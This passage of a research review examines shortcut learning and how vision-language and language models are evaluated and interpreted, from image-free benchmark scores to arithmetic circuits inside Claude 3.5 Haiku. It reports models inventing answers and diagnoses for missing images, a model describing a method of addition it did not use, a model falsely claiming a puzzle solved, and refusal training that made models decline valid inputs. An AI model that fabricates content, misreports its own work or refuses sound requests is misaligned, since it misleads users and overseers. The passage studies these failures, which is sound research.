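| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The procedure would also discard many questions from a sound benchmark. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. B-Clean removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, which is well above that, but this does not mean that 77% were faulty.

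The cleaned scores are also some of the best evidence that the models use images. All three models got every remaining question wrong without the image. A model that ignored images would tend to repeat its wrong answers, or might guess again and get about a quarter right on MMMU-Pro. Gemini-3-Pro got 72.8% right with the images. The cleaned scores on MicroVQA are close to the 20% expected from guessing, so they are not evidence that the images helped with those questions.

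Surviving the procedure also doesn't prove that a question is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a cue can be split between two parts of the input so that neither part reveals anything alone. They found a real example in SNLI, where adding only the premise's last noun to the hypothesis raised a model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. When that noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy is crying, the model answered "contradiction", apparently because children in the training examples smile at cameras. A visual question could similarly have a shortcut that needs only a little information from the picture. Asadi and colleagues accept that B-Clean may miss some flawed questions, and recommend it only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

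### Replications and replies

Gary Marcus called the study damning and concluded, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, "AGI this stuff ain't", meaning that such systems fall short of artificial general intelligence. Asadi and colleagues concluded more narrowly that current benchmarks often cannot show whether models used the images, and wrote that they do not claim models never use them.

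Later work has confirmed that models answer questions about missing images, though how often depends heavily on the set-up. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) found that 14 models did so at rates between 57.3% and 75.0% on 19,004 samples. Carnegie Mellon University reports that in a test there, models asked about missing medical images refused about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. Asadi and colleagues themselves noticed that models pointed out a missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through the interfaces for programmers.

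The drop in score when the image is removed also varies from one set of questions to another. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five models on questions from ten domains, and at least one model answered 46% of them correctly without the image. Providing the image raised accuracy by 1 percentage point in one domain and by 77 in another. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark with few questions that could be answered from the text alone. It reports that removing the image lowered the scores of six open models on the basic questions by between 34 and 61 points. High scores without images are therefore a fault of particular benchmarks that careful design can avoid.

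Ahmed and colleagues attribute the invented answers to training. When the question nearly determines the answer, ignoring the image adds very little to the loss, just as ignoring an animal's shape does when the background predicts the label. The training examples also always include the right image, so the loss does not depend on what a model does when the image is missing, and the model is not trained to decline.

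They therefore trained ten models on questions paired with blank or wrong images, with a refusal as the correct response. The models' rate of unsupported answers to such inputs fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. But the training also made the models sometimes decline when the image was fine. One model did this between 3.5% and 25% of the time, depending on the training run.

### From a flawed benchmark to a model that does not look

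Suppose two models are tested on questions about images, and the wording gives away most of the answers. One model never uses the images, while the other uses them when they are available and otherwise relies on the wording. With the images removed, both could get the same score. A high score without images therefore shows that the test can be passed without them, but not which kind of model was tested.

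Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, made this objection to the work on sentence pairs. They chose examples that a model could probably solve by a shortcut, then rewrote the context so that the right answer changed. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise to put her in the Sahara instead of a green field. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on the usual flawed data, gave the new right answer about three quarters of the time or more for most kinds of change. The exception was changing an open hypothesis to a true one, where it was right 42% of the time. The model could evidently use the premise, though it sometimes followed cues in the hypothesis instead.

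Withholding part of the input from a trained model is also an inconclusive test of whether it learned a shortcut. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT and RoBERTa, which had trained on complete premise-hypothesis pairs, scored only about 35% on MultiNLI without the premise. They may still have learned the shortcut despite these low scores. As Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, an incomplete input is unlike anything in the models' training, so their response to it may be a poor guide to what they normally do.

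Elazar and colleagues instead replaced the premise with one from an unrelated example. The right answer then becomes "neutral", and a model that keeps its old answer has probably not used the premise. On MultiNLI, between 47% and 82% of answers changed, depending on the model, so the models were often relying on the hypothesis alone. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, about 98% or more changed, even though models trained on only part of the input do very well on it. The flaws in a data set were therefore a poor guide to whether models trained on it would ignore part of the input. Accuracy was also a poor guide, since adding mismatched pairs to the training data raised one model's rate of changed answers on MultiNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% but left its accuracy at 89.3%.

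The equivalent test for images uses the same question with two pictures that have different right answers, such as two chest X-rays of which only one shows pneumonia. A model that ignores the picture will give the same answer both times and get one wrong. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes such a condition, using a similar image with a different right answer. The Mirage study withheld images but did not swap them. Reading a model's explanation cannot replace this test, because Asadi and colleagues found that models describe imaginary images in much the same way as real ones.

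Tests that remove or alter the image suggest that open vision-language models use the picture, but not always the relevant part of it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy of such models fell nearly to chance without an image. They then edited pictures to replace the object in the question with something else. When asked whether the original object was there, six models still answered yes between 27% and 63% of the time, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested it. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on images containing an object the models would be unlikely to predict. Degrading that object could change a model's answer, while degrading an equal area elsewhere did not, so the models were using the relevant part of the picture.

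Sometimes the further test does show that a system ignores information it should use. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) examines models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The models still performed well on familiar tasks when the researchers removed the instruction, which on its own might mean only that each scene suggested one obvious task. But when the researchers gave a different instruction in a familiar scene, the robots tended to carry out the old task.

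## Tests that reword or alter problems for language models

The robots that carried out an old task after hearing a new instruction failed to respond to a change that should have affected their behaviour. Researchers test language models in much the same way. They may change a question's meaning while keeping its wording nearly the same, and check whether the answer changes. They may also change a detail that should not matter, such as a person's name in an arithmetic problem, and check whether the answer stays the same. These tests give the model a complete question, unlike the Mirage study, which removed the images.

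### Same words, different meaning

"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that checks only whether all the words of "The actor paid the judge" appear in the other sentence will answer "follows" in both cases.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS around this shortcut, with 30,000 sentence pairs. The second sentence in each pair uses only words from the first, but it follows from the first in only half the pairs. The researchers trained BERT and three other models on MultiNLI, then tested them on HANS. The models were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first, but when it did not, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as a doctor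 seeing a lawyer and a lawyer seeing a doctor.

In MultiNLI, 2,158 pairs fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. Other experiments had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data, which rarely required that ability. After they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, most of the models did very well, though not always on kinds of sentence left out of the added pairs. BERT got 0% on passive sentences where the second sentence followed from the first, probably because the added pairs included many passive sentences where it did not, from which BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut.

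Crowd workers also find HANS hard. They averaged 76%, compared with 92% for similar workers on MultiNLI in another study, though three linguists averaged 97%. Some of the sentences resemble ones that mislead readers in psychology experiments. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people wrongly say that Jerry played the violin. A fall in accuracy alone therefore does not show that a model uses a shortcut. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%), while nearly all the models' errors were on pairs where it did not follow. The word-overlap rule predicts this imbalance, so the imbalance is better evidence of a shortcut than the low scores are.

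HANS sentences come from templates and can sound artificial. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead edited ordinary MultiNLI examples. One language model removed a suspected cue from each example, another checked that the meaning had not changed, and the researchers measured whether the classifier became less confident in the answer associated with the cue. BERT relied on nine of the ten suspected cues and RoBERTa on six. On reviews labelled as positive or negative, the same procedure found no cue that the classifiers relied on, and "correcting" for the suspected ones did not help. These classifiers are small by current standards, and *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that larger versions of the same models did better on such tests.

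### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a less obvious cue than word overlap, the grammatical pattern of a sentence. They use "pattern" to mean a sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb.

Researchers took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording vague, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", so that the words would not reveal the topic. They then trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples.

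The researchers asked the models for the missing name in five wordings. They also put each wording into the pattern of a different subject, for instance by asking about a country in the pattern for genres. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. The questions about Paris only illustrate the wordings, since the experiment used vague statements.

| Wording | Illustration | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
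|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense with the same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different parts of speech | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the largest model's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the pattern came from another subject. The two smaller models fell from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51, so the largest model was no more robust than they were. In the usual pattern, the largest model did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, even though the antonyms disrupted the meaning.

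Shaib and colleagues introduce the effect with a model that still answered "France" when the prompt was "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This example is not typical. In the experiment, the largest model gave the expected answer to only 13% of the nonsense prompts, so the pattern alone was usually not enough to produce that answer. A person given a garbled question about Paris might also guess "France".

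The vague wording also complicates the main result. The words did not indicate whether a sentence was about countries or genres, so the pattern was one of the few clues to which kind of answer to give. A model that gave the wrong kind after the pattern changed may have been using the available clues sensibly. The experiment does show that models learn a link between pattern and subject when the training data contain one. Models probably learn such links less strongly from ordinary text, where most patterns occur with many subjects.

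The evidence for off-the-shelf models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in a test that asked models to classify short messages as positive or negative. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 had an accuracy of 0.85 on familiar patterns and 0.48 on unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But the researchers could not see which patterns were in each model's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it did not. Sorting prompts by success makes a gap in accuracy likely whatever its cause. Only OLMo-2 was definitely trained on the data in question, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

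### Rewritten school arithmetic

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems that developers long used as a standard test. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant remark. Here is one with a remark, slightly reworded:

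> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of those are slightly smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the 25 models solved. They are all models from 2024.

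| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered the smaller models' scores by several points and GPT-4o's by almost nothing. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding conditions sharply lowered the small models' scores, but not that of o1-preview, the strongest of the five models. Only adding irrelevant remarks lowered every model's score by a lot, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark often did not help. The models tended to turn any remark into a mathematical operation. For example, when a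 problem mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, o1-preview subtracted 10% from the current bill.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models were probably matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally. Critics replied that much of the effect came from the altered problems themselves.

### Whether the altered problems were fair

Some variation in scores is due to chance. If a model solves each problem with probability *p*, its number of correct answers on *N* problems has a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.8 and *N* = 100, the standard deviation is 4, so scores between 72 and 88 would be unremarkable. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors used this reasoning in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) to argue that the spread across the 50 versions was no wider than expected.

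They also found signs that the altered problems were harder. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers like the original ones and 82.1% with the template's. This 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test, but it comes from a single template, and the gap for Llama 3 8B was only 0.8 points. People who know how to solve a problem also make more slips when the numbers get bigger, and this isn't usually taken as a sign that they have stopped reasoning.

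Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the sums in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. Over a solution with four sums, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 8. They accepted that their results would not be statistically significant on the critics' assumptions, but they rejected the critics' view of chance. They thought anyone who truly understood a problem should solve every version in which only the names differ, so luck should play no part. That standard is reasonable for names, but few people would meet it across thousands of problems.

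Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the original open models, using a method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The altered problems contained larger numbers, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. Of the other four, Phi-2 stopped losing accuracy when it could write a program and leave the arithmetic to a computer, and Gemma 2B stopped when the prompt made it list the known quantities first. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns. The test had only 100 original problems, so models without a significant change may still have lost some accuracy. Even so, these results make the drops poor support for a general claim about language models.

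The irrelevant remarks may not all have been irrelevant. A pupil might suppose that a teacher would not mention small kiwis without a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun of the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On the full set, accuracy dropped about as much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem whose remark a reasonable solver might use, such as one reporting that three of a player's three-point baskets had turned out to be worth two. On the remaining 117 problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

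So the 2024 scores do not reliably describe current models, which seem unaffected by a remark that plainly does not matter. The rerun could have missed a small drop in scores because it used only 117 problems. Its judges were also language models, which might have rejected the remarks that language models misread. Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the remarks, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, but the drop was negligible on Claude Opus's selection too.

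Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a pupil who really understood the mathematics would not vary as the models did when only the names changed, but they did not run the obvious control of testing people. HANS had human scores to compare with the models' errors. Without such scores for their problems, it is hard to tell whether answering 185 kiwis is a fault peculiar to language models or a common way to misread a badly worded problem.

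### Puzzles of increasing length

Several of the same researchers then turned to puzzles, which they could make longer without changing the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The researchers asked reasoning models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, to list every move.

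The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, often around eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. Including the algorithm in the prompt did not help, so finding a method was not their only difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop a general ability to solve problems.

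Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the tests for the collapse. In River Crossing, another of the study's puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, yet the study marked the models wrong for failing to solve these cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the error and states that *N* pairs can cross in a boat for *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. The error does not account for the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

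Lawsen also pointed to the length of the answers. Each move takes about 10 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. Most of the models failed well before that. Lawsen suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some incomplete answers, but not the illegal moves that the study's simulators also recorded. *BeyondBench* (2025), a later test that generates new problems, includes a transcript with an illegal move. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves with seven disks and then put the fifth disk on top of the third. Its answer ended at move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was solved, although seven disks need 127 moves.

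A low rate of random slips could by itself make accuracy collapse on longer puzzles. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets all *T* tokens right with probability *p*ᵀ. At one slip per thousand tokens, it would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten. But the slips were not simply random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. A constant rate of slips would put the first mistake at about the same point in both.

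Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether carrying out a long procedure without mistakes is part of reasoning or a separate skill. Someone who understands the Tower of Hanoi could easily make a mistake while writing out 1,023 moves, but neither side tested people. The scores come from early 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of what reasoning models can do at the end of 2026.

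### Memorised questions and shortcuts

A model may also have met the test questions in training. Fresh questions of the same kind will expose memorised answers, though not shortcuts.

Changing the numbers in a problem gives a rough measure of how much a model's score depends on memorised answers, because a model that recited the old answer would nearly always be wrong. Gemma 2 9B solved 87% of the original problems and 79% of the altered ones, so recited answers could account for only about 8 points of its score, and part of that drop may have come from harder arithmetic. This method cannot detect a model that has memorised the steps of a solution and fills in the new numbers.

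Shaib and colleagues propose using the pattern across all the scores to distinguish the possibilities. In the simplified version below, "spoiled meaning" covers both antonyms and nonsense.

| What the model has learned | Exact wording | Synonyms | Spoiled meaning | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | High | High | Low | High |
| The exact prompt | High | Low | Low | Low |
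| The fact, such as Paris going with France | High | High | High | High |
| A link between certain words and a subject | High | High | Low | Low |
| A link between a sentence pattern and a subject | High | High | High | Low |

Real models' results do not always fit a single row. The largest OLMo-2 fits the last row when the prompts contain antonyms but not when they contain nonsense. Llama 4 kept nearly the same scores on one task when the pattern changed, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. But a model that could do the task despite odd wording would produce much the same scores.

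Familiarity may also explain why, in the puzzle study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, which has far shorter solutions. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. Lawsen's result may have the same explanation, because many programming textbooks print the Tower of Hanoi program and a model could reproduce it from memory. Asking for a program that solves a puzzle with newly invented rules would be a better test.

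## What looking inside the models shows

A puzzle with newly invented rules would still test only a model's answers, and different methods can produce the same answers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that evaluators should examine mechanisms as well as scores. Last-layer retraining, for example, showed that networks that misclassified birds had still learned what the birds look like. Interpretability is the study of the computation inside trained models. Researchers can read every number in a network, but it is hard to work out what millions or billions of them do together.

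### Heat maps and the photographer's tag

A heat map colours each part of a picture according to how much it contributed to a model's answer. One common method takes the model's score for a label such as "horse" and divides it among the units in the last layer by how much each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels.

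Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps to examine an older type of image classifier that was good at recognising horses. On some pictures, the map highlighted a photographer's tag in the corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. The researchers confirmed that the tag mattered by editing the pictures. When they removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Pfungst had likewise tested his observations by giving the signals on purpose.

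A single heat map may also miss a pattern that recurs across a collection. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained sound classifiers on clips in which one sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers did significantly worse when the second sound was missing. The researchers found the moments in each clip that most affected the answer, had six audio models describe them, and used a language model to pick out recurring descriptions. This method clearly exposed three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, birdsong with wind, it produced only the vague label "continuous sound".

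### Faults in models trained without labels

The horse classifier learned from labelled pictures. Many newer systems start from a model that learned, without labels, to turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. Other developers then train small classifiers on those lists. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined such models with heat maps that show which shared features of two images make their lists similar.

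One of the models, PubMedCLIP, had learned from a large collection of X-rays. A classifier built on it to detect COVID-19 was right 88.6% of the time, counting both classes equally. It made no mistakes on scans from one of the two sources, an older collection with no COVID-19 cases. On the other source, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the scans that didn't show the disease. The pair maps showed that PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 scans as similar because of text printed on them. The classifier inherited this cue from PubMedCLIP without its developers choosing it.

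General image models had similar faults. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo, and adding the logo to every truck picture lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched pictures of fish by the people in them. When all the pictures contained people, accuracy at naming the fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

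Kauffmann and colleagues mostly blame the training methods. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the photograph is enough to match them by. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and writing in an image often helps with that. The researchers' description of the models as unresponsive to fish seems too strong, because a classifier that still names the right kind of fish more than three quarters of the time must be getting some information about fish.

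They also tested a simple detector of factory defects, which compares a new picture *x* with pictures *u*ⱼ of sound products. Its score is

*f*(*x*) = softmin over *j* of ‖*x* − *u*ⱼ‖²,

which is roughly the squared distance to the most similar sound product. A high score indicates a defect. The detector missed only 4% of defects until the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the pictures, one that removes fine visual noise. It then missed 26%. The noise had been raising the scores, so improving the pictures made the detector worse.

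An ordinary heat map would have revealed little of the problem, because it mostly highlighted the real defects. The problem became clear only when the researchers separated the contributions of fine and coarse patterns. A heat map shows where the evidence a model uses is located, but the model can still use the wrong property of the right region.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers need other tools to study language models, because much of what matters in them is not located in any part of the input. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Because a single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a more readable substitute model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable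 thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They traced how the features influenced one another on a given prompt, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to check the result.

Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once:

1. *Rough size.* Features for the approximate size of each number activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
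2. *Last digit.* Features for the last digits activate one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".
3. *Combination.* Both paths raise the probability of answers that fit them, and 95 fits both.

Neither path adds the numbers, but together they can give the exact sum. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the sum is the closest number with the right last digit. Here the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, so the answer is 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. The method taught in schools needs no estimate and works for numbers of any length. For a sum in the tens of thousands, the two-path method would still need an estimate that is off by less than 5, which is a much smaller error relative to the sum.

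When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. But inside the model they found the same two paths as before and no sign of carrying. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do addition in some other way, so its explanation was not good evidence of how it had added the numbers.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a messier version of this in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. The researchers identified the parts of a model that mattered for a problem such as 226 − 68 by replacing one part's activity with its activity on an unrelated problem and measuring how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between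 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each makes the right answer, 158, slightly more likely, but none determines it alone.

The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems where that type should apply. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb, rather than memorising sums or following an algorithm. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had, on average, more relevant neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

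The two studies agree more than they seem to. Lindsey and colleagues also call the two paths heuristics, and both studies found units that respond to a range of results or to a simple property of the numbers. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns people can recognise. They also note that their models treat a number like 226 as a single symbol, which makes a digit-by-digit method hard to learn, so models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

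### Reused parts and intermediate steps

The model reuses parts of its addition circuit in other contexts, so the circuit is more than a set of remembered sums. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. The citation contains no plus sign or request to add, so the model must apply the rule to quantities it has worked out from the context.

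Other circuits contain steps that the prompt does not mention. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The researchers found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", consistent with a memorised link between the two cities. They also found a two-step path, in which "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model can therefore use both a shortcut and a more general method to produce the same answer, which a test score would not reveal.

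The model also sometimes prepares for words it has not yet reached. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", it activated features for "rabbit" before starting the next line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, both the rhyming word and earlier words in the line changed. They also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its next line with the matching word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or the tools sometimes fail to detect planning.

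Another experiment bears on Marcus's claim that neural networks cannot recombine what they know. The model used many of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers could change the operation from opposite to synonym, the word from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer, without changing the rest. Features taken from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese. But the swap from opposite to synonym worked only when the features were set to about four times their normal strength, so the parts were less cleanly interchangeable than words in a sentence.

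### Othello boards and planetary orbits

A model that predicts a sequence well may have learned something about the world that produces the sequence. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a test of this idea on a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, and it was able to predict what was on each square of the board.

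That alone would not show that the model uses the information, so the researchers edited the internal activity to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* takes this as confirmation that the representation plays a causal role.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, set a harder test: whether a model relies on such a representation when it learns something new. They did not look inside the model. They trained it a little further on a new task and examined how it extrapolated from a few examples. Their main model had trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions of the next position were almost perfect. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

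*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model that predicted orbits by working out forces should need few examples to report those forces. Vafa and colleagues provided 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the model's predictions of the rest were poor. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and not on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions led to the correct law every time.

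Their results for Othello were similar. They trained models on arbitrary yes/no labels for boards, then checked whether the models treated identical boards alike and different boards differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 on identical boards and 0.62 on different ones. A transformer starting from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the researchers trained a model to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction, so the loss at that point does not reward telling them apart.

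These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Editing the board representation changes the moves a model predicts, so the model uses the representation for the task it was trained on. The representation may still be incomplete, and the model may not rely on it for a different task. Nikankin and colleagues also cite work that found an Othello model computes legal moves using many separate heuristics. Such heuristics can produce a representation of the board.

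The failure on orbits may also be due more to that model's design than to learning from sequences. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially gave each bin an unrelated random code. The model had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

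Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up. With a long history of positions, the model then fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. They next limited the model to the most recent positions. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give the next position approximately as

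***r***(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2***r***(*t*) − ***r***(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* ***r***(*t*) Δ*t*² / |***r***(*t*)|³,

where ***r*** is the planet's position relative to the sun and *M* is the sun's mass. The last two positions are therefore enough for someone who knows the force, but not for fitting an ellipse. Under this limit, Liu and colleagues report, the model developed internal representations of force.

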